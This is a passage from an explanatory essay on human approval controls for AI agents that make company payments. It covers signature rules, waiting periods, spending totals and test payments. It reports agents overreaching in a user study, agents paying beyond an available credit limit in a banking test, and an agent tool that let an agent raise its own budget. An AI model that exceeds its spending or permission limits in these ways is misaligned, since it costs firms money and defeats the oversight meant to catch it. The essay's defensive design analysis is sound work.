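Written rules gave the weakest protection because participants set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", which left them to decide during the day, and they usually approved. People had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through in this group. In 56 cases, a participant was asked to approve an action after answering "never" to a similar example before the day began, and in 24 of those cases the participant approved it. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control.

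After statistical adjustment, the group with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved everything. The gap with the model-reviewed group was 14.5 points, but it wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan recruited part of the rules group later, without random assignment, though the result was similar among the people who joined at the start. The comparison of approval rates is less reliable because people who had chosen "never" for a category didn't see those requests, so the people who answered them were more permissive.

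The experiment had no second approver, but its figures allow a rough estimate. In the group that approved every action, people let through 40% of the overreach. If two members of that group had judged each action separately, and their judgments had been unrelated, both would have approved 16%. But approval rates varied widely between actions. Thirty of the 34 participants approved an unrequested phone call to the airport, while only seven approved a public post about the trip. Allowing for this variation, two people picked at random would both have approved about 20%. The second person would therefore have stopped roughly half of what the first let through, but very little of the overreach that looked helpful.

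That estimate comes from ordinary people making $12 and $25 purchases in a simulation, where mistakes had no real consequences. Some of them may also have welcomed the phone call, so an approval wasn't always an error. A controller reviewing a $250,000 payment has more at stake and more training. Unlike the participants, she also faces people who have worked to deceive her.

### Do second signatures only spread blame?

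Some managers object that a second signature lets each signer rely on the other to check the payment and blame the other after a loss. The Barings inquiry partly supports this objection. Leeson reported to several managers, and according to Hansard, none of them accepted responsibility for his activities for the whole of 1994.

Experiments also find that people work less hard when they think someone else is doing the same work. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 people inspected images of circuit boards for defects. Half worked alone. The others received boards that a robot had already inspected and could see which defects it had marked. On the last boards, the robot missed five defects. People working alone found 4.2 of these on average, and people working after the robot found 3.3, although both groups spent about the same time looking.

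If this happens with payments, two approvers may catch fewer bad payments than two independent checks would, and possibly fewer than one approver alone. Suppose Ana and Dee would each miss 10% of bad payments when working alone, but 30% when each expects the other to check. If their misses are unrelated, 9% of bad payments get past both, which is barely better than the 10% that would get past either one working alone. If they tend to miss the same payments, the share can rise above 10%.

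The objection is strongest when two people attest to the same vague thing, and much weaker when each approver vouches for a different fact. The firm could have Ana confirm that she phoned the supplier and checked the account number, and Dee confirm that the goods arrived and the price matches the contract. Ana alone would then be responsible for confirming the account number. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000) that people made fewer automation errors when the researchers held them accountable for accuracy or overall performance, which suggests that clear responsibility changes how people check, not only whom the firm blames.

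A second signature can be worth having even if it rarely catches a mistake, because a dishonest employee would still need an accomplice. In The Business Times, Wei You Pan of MongoDB accepts that a checkpoint may be necessary for audit or accountability even if people seldom intervene, but he argues that a bank should be able to explain which risk the checkpoint controls. A firm that keeps Dee's signature to deter employee theft shouldn't assume that it also protects against forged invoices.

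### Separate evidence

Several of the failures above would have ended differently if one approver had used a source that the others hadn't. The simplest way to do this is to hide the agent's answer until the approver has found her own, so that she can't approve by just agreeing with it. For the $250,000 payment, Ana would phone the supplier and type the account number she hears into a blank field. Ordinary software would compare it with the order and only then show her the agent's number. Dee would enter the amount due under the contract in the same way.

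Having Ana find and type the number herself makes the check independent rather than joint, but slower. Typing takes a few seconds, while finding the number may take ten minutes, and suppliers don't always answer the phone. The check is also no longer independent if Ana copies the number from the invoice that the agent read.

### A statement that people can read

The Revlon approvers had a screen full of fields, and the Bybit signers had a page that described a different transaction. In both cases, the people needed to see what would happen if they approved. For the example, ordinary software could produce a statement like this from the exact order whose digest the approvers will sign:

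```
Money leaving the firm:    $250,000
Amount due under contract: $250,000
Payee:                     new supplier, never paid before
Account country:           differs from supplier's address
Can the bank reverse it?   probably not after today
Changes to roles or rules: none
```

The first two lines would have exposed the Revlon mistake. The last would have exposed the Bybit transaction, as long as the thieves didn't control the software that wrote that line. The agent shouldn't write any of these lines.

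A specific list can also improve the check itself. In *Checking it twice*, White and colleagues (2010) compared two checklists for chemotherapy pumps in a simulation. Nurses found 38% of the planted errors with the old, general checklist and 55% with a new one that named the particular items to compare. They still missed almost half of the errors with the new list, so the firm can't treat a good screen as a substitute for good evidence.

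### Fewer requests

People who receive constant requests tend to approve them without reading. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the login standards body OpenID Foundation, warns that users will face thousands of authorisation requests as agents spread and will approve them by reflex. Medicine has long had this problem with computer warnings. Van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) reviewed research on prescribing software and found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 93% of the agent's permission requests.

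High approval rates don't prove that approvers are careless. If 99 of 100 requests are harmless, a perfect approver would approve 99% of all requests. To judge whether approvers are careful, a firm has to know how many of the bad requests they stop, and neither the alert figures nor Anthropic's figure includes that.

Yan's experiment also doesn't support the idea that fewer requests are enough. People in the model-reviewed group had 10 requests instead of 18 and spent about 50% longer on each, yet they approved slightly more of the overreach. Eighteen requests in a few minutes may be too few to tire anyone, so the experiment is weak evidence about an approver who has seen 400 in a day. Still, it gives the firm a reason to test whether getting fewer requests makes Dee any better at her job.

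The usual ways to reduce approval requests also have drawbacks. South points out that approving a whole class of actions in advance conflicts with the principle that a program should have only the access it needs. For payments, limits on amounts can reduce the number of requests somewhat. Merging requests can also help, if the approver sees 12 invoices from one new supplier as one question about the supplier rather than 12 questions about sums. But each item in the batch must still be checked against the contract, and ordinary software can make most of those comparisons before Dee opens the batch.

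### Test payments among real ones

People are more likely to miss errors when errors are rare. In a laboratory search task modelled on baggage screening, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (*Rare items often missed in visual searches*, 2005) found that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. If one payment in a thousand is wrong, Dee could work for months without seeing one, and may come to expect that the next payment will be fine too.

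Airports respond by having the X-ray machine insert pictures of weapons into images of real bags. The screener learns at once whether she caught the fake weapon, and her employer learns how many she catches. A firm could do the same with payments. Someone outside the treasury and control departments would write bad orders, each with its own forged invoice or altered account number, and add them to the approvers' queues. The payment software must have a list of these orders and block them even if they are approved. The agent that prepares payments should not have access to the list, because it might mark the orders as tests.

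With such tests, the firm can measure how often its own second approver stops bad payments that the first one misses. Suppose Ana and Dee each review the same 100 bad test payments without seeing the other's decision. Ana approves 20 of them, and Dee stops 12 of those 20, or 60%. If Dee stopped 80% of all 100, the lower rate on the payments Ana missed suggests that the two tend to miss the same things. The firm can examine the eight payments that both approved to find out why.

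With a result of 12 out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. The firm would need several hundred tests, which it could spread over a year, to know whether a new screen or procedure had improved the rate. The tests should also change as criminals' methods do, because an approver who has learned to spot forged letterheads may have no practice spotting requests sent from a hijacked mailbox.

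Too many tests might lead approvers to assume that any suspicious order is probably a test, and to reject it without reporting it even when a thief has taken over the supplier's mailbox. The firm can reduce that risk by requiring approvers to make the same phone call and file the same report for every order they reject, and by telling them an order was a test only after they have done both.

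## How many approvers should be required, from which roles and above what amount?

For the $250,000 payment, the firm should require approval from one treasurer and one controller, mainly because that rule still protects the firm when one attack compromises a whole department. A stricter rule would make theft harder, but it would also take more staff time and delay more payments when an approver is away.

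No rule is best in every situation. *Asynchronous Authentication* (Mouallem and Eyal, 2023) studies rules that should accept the rightful owner of an account and refuse a thief, when either may hold some of the credentials. It proves that if two such rules differ, then apart from trivial cases each works in some situation where the other fails. For example, if the only two people in one role are ill, "any two of five" still lets the firm pay, while "one treasurer and one controller" doesn't. If a thief controls the accounts of two people in the same role, only the role rule stops him. To choose between the rules, the firm has to estimate how likely each situation is.

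### Availability and compromise

Suppose that on a given day each approver has a 90% chance of being available and a 2% chance that a thief controls their account, and that all these events are independent. These figures are invented for illustration.

If any two of five approvers can authorize a payment, the firm can't pay when fewer than two are available. A thief would need control of at least two approvers' accounts.

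- Firm can pay: 1 − 0.1⁵ − 5 × 0.9 × 0.1⁴ = 99.95%
- Thief can pay himself: 1 − 0.98⁵ − 5 × 0.02 × 0.98⁴ = 0.38%

Under "one treasurer and one controller", each side needs at least one person from each team.

- Firm can pay: (1 − 0.1³) × (1 − 0.1²) = 0.999 × 0.99 = 98.9%
- Thief can pay himself: (1 − 0.98³) × (1 − 0.98²) = 0.0588 × 0.0396 = 0.23%

So far the role rule has only a modest advantage. It cuts the thief's chance of success by about two-fifths, but it leaves the firm stuck on about one day in 90 instead of one in 2,000.

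If there is also a 1% chance that a single attack, such as a forged message to the treasurers' shared inbox, compromises all three treasurers, the thief's chance under "any two of five" rises to 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0038 = 1.38%, because that attack alone gives him enough approvers. Under the role rule he still needs a controller's account, which he has about 4% of the time (1 − 0.98²), so his chance is 0.01 × 0.0396 + 0.99 × 0.0023 = 0.27%.

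The same method gives these results for other rules:

| Rule | Firm can pay | Thief succeeds, independent failures only | Thief succeeds, with the attack on the treasury team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any two of five | 99.95% | 0.38% | 1.38% |
| Any three of five | 99.1% | 0.008% | 1.01% |
| Any four of five | 91.9% | under 0.001% | 0.04% |
| One treasurer and one controller | 98.9% | 0.23% | 0.27% |
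| Two treasurers and one controller | 96.2% | 0.005% | 0.04% |
| One treasurer and both controllers | 80.9% | 0.002% | 0.003% |

Requiring approvers from named roles mainly protects against failures that affect one team together. If failures were always independent, requiring any three of five approvers would be far safer than requiring one treasurer and one controller. With the attack on the treasury team, however, the three-of-five rule is almost four times as easy to defeat, because the three treasurers can approve a transaction by themselves.

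Better security for individual accounts doesn't change this. If the firm halved each approver's risk to 1%, the thief's chance would fall only from 1.38% to 1.10% under "any two of five", but from 0.27% to 0.08% under the role rule. An attack that reaches both teams, such as stealing the administrator's password, would still defeat every rule in the table.

If the thief aims at the $250,000 payment, the role rule reduces the expected loss by 1.11% of the payment, or about $2,800, compared with "any two of five". It also raises the chance of a delay on any given day by about 1.05 percentage points. "Any two of five" would be the cheaper rule only if a day's delay cost more than about $264,000, which is more than the payment itself. Without the attack on the treasury team, that threshold would be only about $36,000.

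Delays are more common than the table shows because makers cannot approve their own transactions. If Dee instructed the agent, only Eli can approve as controller, so the firm can pay on 89.9% of days instead of 98.9%. Absences also cluster around holidays.

### A formula for the number of signatures

Ray and Saraswathi (2025), in *Optimal Threshold Signatures in Bitcoin*, treat the same problem mathematically. If the wallet holds *V*, the owner can gather enough signatures with probability *p* and a thief can with probability *q*, they set:

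Expected loss = ½ × *V* × *p* × *q* + *V* × (1 − *p*)

The ½ is there because they assume an even chance of loss when both the owner and the thief have enough signatures. They write the threshold as a fraction, τ = *k*/*n*, and assume that *p* = 1 − *a*τ²/2 and *q* = 1 − *b*τ²/2, where *a* and *b* measure how quickly a higher threshold shuts out the owner and the thief, respectively. The expected loss is then smallest at τ = √(1/*a* − 1/*b*). For *a* = 1 and *b* = 2.5, that is 0.77, closer to four of five than to three of five.

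Better security justifies requiring more signatures. Keeping keys in a safe raises *b*, so each extra signature does more to stop the thief for the same inconvenience to the owner.

The formula fits a person's Bitcoin savings better than a firm's payments. It assumes that an owner who can't gather enough signatures has lost everything, but a firm that can't reach Eli today can usually pay tomorrow. It also leaves out who the signers are, so Ana and Ben count the same as Ana and Dee.

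### Above what amount?

A further approver is worth the cost if the expected saving exceeds the price of the review. Suppose a share *w* of payments are wrong, the existing approver misses a share *m* of those, and another approver would stop a share *s* of what the existing one misses. If a review costs *c* and a wrong payment is a total loss, the extra review pays for itself above this amount:

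Break-even amount = *c* ÷ (*w* × *m* × *s*)

Suppose one payment in a thousand is wrong, the existing approver misses 10% of those, a second approver stops half of those missed, and each review costs $10. The second review then breaks even at a payment of $10 ÷ (0.001 × 0.1 × 0.5) = $200,000. If one payment in 50 to new suppliers is wrong, the break-even amount for them falls to $10,000. The firm may choose lower limits, because a second approver also deters theft by employees and because one large loss could ruin it.

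The table below sets out a policy for the firm. It keeps the example's $100,000 limit and adds a criterion for whether the bank can still recall the payment.

| Amount | Known payee, bank can recall it | Known payee, bank can't recall it | New payee or changed bank details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $5,000 | No approver; software compares it with the contract | One controller | One treasurer and one controller |
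| $5,000 to $99,999 | One controller | One treasurer and one controller | One treasurer and one controller, then a one-day wait |
| $100,000 to $999,999 | One treasurer and one controller | One treasurer and one controller | One treasurer and one controller, then a one-day wait |
| $1 million or more | One treasurer and one controller | Two treasurers and one controller | Two treasurers and one controller, then a one-day wait |

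In this example the agent works for the treasurers, so when a payment needs only one approval, it comes from a controller. The $250,000 payment needs approval from both a treasurer and a controller, as well as a one-day wait.

Even a $50 payment to a new supplier needs approval from both roles, although the break-even amount is much higher. The software treats a supplier as known once the firm has paid it, so a thief could send a $50 invoice and follow it with one for $90,000. The approvers are in effect reviewing the bank account that all later payments will use.

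Ordinary software should choose the table's row and column, using the original records. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes an insurance process in which several programs each remove one warning for a defensible reason, until too few remain to trigger a manager's review. Similarly, an agent that merges duplicate supplier records could match a thief's new company to an old supplier, so the payee would no longer count as new.

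### How this compares with published guidance

The Security Alliance, a group that works on the security of digital currencies, publishes guidance with dollar amounts. In *Planning & Classification*, Patka, Arone and colleagues rate a wallet's financial exposure as low below $100,000, medium up to $1 million, high up to $10 million and critical above that. They suggest requiring approval from three of five signers for a small treasury and four of seven for a large one. The group's *Secure multisig best practices* recommends at least three signers, a 50% threshold, and seven or more signers for wallets holding $1 million or more.

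These amounts refer to everything a wallet controls, while the firm's table applies to each payment. The suggested thresholds count signers without naming roles, but Security Alliance's checklist, *SFC*, includes a check on whether signers come from enough different roles, organisations and places that no single event can compromise the required number. A three-of-five rule would fail that check at the firm. To pass, a threshold must be higher than the number of signers in any one department, so under a four-of-seven rule no department should have more than three signers.

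Amazon Web Services (AWS) is a vendor, and much of its advice explains how to use its own products. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts agents' actions by impact and reversibility into those that need no approval, those that go ahead while staff are notified, and those that wait for a person to approve them. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* lists financial transactions among the actions that need stricter approval, but lets the customer decide whether to require one reviewer or several. Neither page sets an amount or requires approvers from different roles. The firm could apply the middle category to payments under $5,000 by notifying a controller of each one.

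Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, also sort actions by impact and reversibility. They warn that having too few categories leads to harmless actions being blocked, and that too many are hard to maintain. Twelve combinations are probably about as many as the firm's staff could remember.

### Limits on totals

An agent that may not pay more than $50,000 without approval could still move $250,002 by sending six payments of $41,667, because the check applies to each payment separately. Kurady and colleagues describe a smaller case, in which a company limits its purchasing agent to $100 per purchase and $250 per day. Software that checks only single purchases would allow the agent to make three purchases of $90, although the $270 total exceeds the daily limit. The company has to add a check on the total, because a more accurate check of single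 purchases wouldn't help.

If the firm's software applied the $50,000 limit to each supplier's total over the most recent 30 days, it would stop the second payment of $41,667, which would bring the total to $83,334. The limit should not reset each calendar month, because the agent could then use one month's allowance on 31 May and the next month's on 1 June.

A thief can evade a per-supplier limit by inventing several suppliers. Kurady and colleagues point out that a total is wrong if the software can't tell that several names belong to one party. The firm can group suppliers by bank account, tax number and address, but a careful thief will vary all three, so the firm also needs a limit on the total the agent pays to all recipients without approval.

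An agent's spending limit must also cover any agents it starts. If an agent with a $50,000 limit can start ten others with the same limit, together they can spend $550,000. In *Concordat* (2026), a programming tool for agents, an agent that hands over work gives the helper part of its own budget, so the total stays the same. An early version accepted negative amounts, so an agent could increase its own budget by assigning a helper a negative one. Separate permissions can also add up. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol, approves a payment if any one of an agent's policies allows it, so a firm that grants several policies should check what they permit together.

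Agents are poor at keeping such totals themselves. In a task from *Bank-World* (2026), a test of agents on banking work, a company had already used or committed most of its $40,000 credit facility, leaving $7,686.22 for paying suppliers. In all 32 attempts, agents instructed payments above that amount. In 31 of them, they instructed $19,000, which is what would have been available without the $11,313.78 already borrowed. The researchers inspected one agent's record and found that it had looked up that debt but left it out of the calculation.

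Six payments of $41,667 may also be legitimate instalments. A treasurer and a controller can approve the schedule once, limited to one supplier, one bank account, a maximum amount and six months. AWS recommends such narrow limits for any standing approval, and advises against standing approvals for high-risk operations unless someone reconfirms them regularly. The firm's controller could confirm each instalment against the work delivered.

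### Changes to bank details and to the policy

The firm should choose the approvers for a change of bank details based on the total future payments the change would redirect. If the firm pays a supplier $40,000 a month, a false change could cost $480,000 in a year. The usual phone call to the supplier to confirm the change should go to the number on file before the request.

Software that reviews an agent's "first payment" may not review its first payment to each payee. *AESP*, for example, can require review of an agent's first successful payment under a policy. After one reviewed payment to an honest supplier, the agent could pay a stranger under the same policy without triggering that check again, unless the policy listed the permitted recipients.

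A policy change needs at least as many approvers as the largest payment it would allow. Tightening a limit carries less risk, so a single controller could do it immediately. *AESP* makes a similar distinction by requiring a person to authorise any change that gives an agent broader permissions.

Agents also need the current version of the policy. In a test case from *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a supervisor asks an agent to register a payment of 86,400 and to approve it if it is within her limit. The file the agent would probably open first gives her limit as $100,000, but a later notice reduced it to $50,000 four days before the request. The agent should register the payment and refer the approval to the finance manager. A firm can avoid approvals based on an outdated limit by having the policy engine store the limit in one place and apply it, whatever the agent has read.

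### Waiting periods

A waiting period before a transaction takes effect gives the other approvers time to notice what two of them have signed. Drift, a digital-currency trading platform, had no waiting period when thieves took about $280 million from it on 1 April 2026. Bloomberg's *A $280 Million Crypto Hack Exposes a Human Weak Link in DeFi* (2026) attributes that figure to Drift itself. According to QuillAudits, a security company that sells monitoring, Drift had moved control of its system on 27 March to a five-member council in which any two members could approve a transaction, with no waiting period. BlockSec, another security company, reported that the attacker used phishing or misleading requests to get two members to sign harmful transactions in advance, then used their signatures later.

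A one-day wait might have let the other three members see the transactions and stop them, if someone was watching. The signatures should also have expired. Drift said the attack involved durable nonces, a feature of its network that keeps a signed transaction valid until someone uses it.

The firm should let any one of its five approvers stop a payment during the wait, because a wrongly stopped payment usually costs much less than a theft. But this would also let a thief who controls one account block payments, and on the earlier figures there is about a 10% chance (1 − 0.98⁵) that a thief controls at least one. The firm should therefore send a stopped payment to a treasurer and a controller who haven't yet handled it, rather than cancel it permanently.

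The right length for a waiting period depends on who is watching. For some wallets, Security Alliance's *Use case specific requirements* calls for an outside monitor to report at least 48 business hours before the waiting period ends, so the wait must be longer than two working days. That would be too slow for most supplier payments but reasonable for a change to the payment policy. Any change that shortens the waiting period should itself wait for the full existing period, because otherwise a thief could set the period to zero before making a transfer.

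### When nobody answers

If an approver doesn't reply, the payment should wait. A rule that treated silence as consent would let a thief get a payment through by submitting it on the evening before a holiday. AWS recommends passing an unanswered request to another reviewer or falling back to a safe default, which usually means blocking the action.

Freezing an account after a suspected theft protects money, so it shouldn't need the same approvals as a payment. Patka and colleagues suggest requiring two of four signers for an emergency freeze, even when the exposure is critical, which is fewer than they suggest for a large treasury. The firm could let any one approver freeze payments and require both roles to unfreeze them.

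The firm should name substitutes for ordinary absences in advance, from the same department or with the same independence from the treasury. If Gus, the controllers' stand-in, can approve every day, the firm can pay on 99.8% of days instead of 98.9%, but the thief's chance of success rises from 0.27% to 0.40% because he has a third controller to attack. It is safer to let Gus approve only while Dee or Eli is away, and to end his authority automatically on a set date.

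An emergency override covers the remaining cases, such as a flood that cuts off both controllers and Gus on the day the firm must pay for electricity. The firm could allow a treasurer and a company director to release the payment together under these conditions:

- The payee is known, and its bank details haven't changed in the last 30 days.
- All overrides in a month add up to no more than $50,000.
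- The software alerts all five approvers immediately, and the authority lapses after 24 hours.
- A controller who took no part reviews the payment within two working days.

The later review can't recover the money, so the monthly total should be a sum the firm can afford to lose. The override should never cover policy changes. It couldn't be used for the $250,000 payment either, so the supplier would have to wait.

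A firm should also practise overrides. Security Alliance asks teams that handle emergencies to test their alert system regularly and run a full simulation with all signers every year. Frequent real overrides would suggest that the firm has too few controllers or its limits are too low.

### Firms too small to separate roles

Choice Escrow, a small American company that handled money for property sales, twice turned down its bank's offer of dual control. The company said dual control would be inconvenient because it generally used only one employee for wire transfers, according to the law firm Bernstein Shur (2014). A third party then sent a fraudulent $440,000 wire from the company's account. An appeals court decided that the bank didn't have to bear the loss, as Orrick's *Eighth Circuit Holds Bank That Complied With Reasonable Security Procedures Not Responsible* (2014) reports.

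The court relied partly on the independence of two employees. LexBlog's *Court rejects transactional analysis as requirement for commercially reasonable security procedure* (2014) quotes the court's reasoning that one recipient in every few thousand falls for a malicious e-mail, so two people at one company would rarely fall for the same scam. If each has a one in 5,000 chance of being fooled and their mistakes are independent, the chance that both are fooled is one in 25 million. That reasoning is sound for mass e-mails but weaker when an AI agent shows both employees the same forged invoice, or when a thief has studied two people who share an office.

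A firm with only an owner and a bookkeeper can still have one of them instruct the agent and the other approve. If each is available on 90% of days, both are available on 81%, so they would probably require two people only for large payments and new payees. An outside accountant can act as the controller for new payees. She needs the power to refuse a new bank account, but not the power to send money, and she should get the contract and the supplier's phone number from a source other than the agent.

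Someone who works alone can't separate duties, but can limit how much one mistake costs. They can let the agent pay only known suppliers, set a low daily limit at the bank and require a one-day wait before paying any new payee. The bank, rather than the agent's software, should enforce the limit and the wait, and send alerts to a phone the agent can't use. The wait gives the person time to call the supplier after the pressure of an "urgent" invoice has passed, though it doesn't provide a second opinion.
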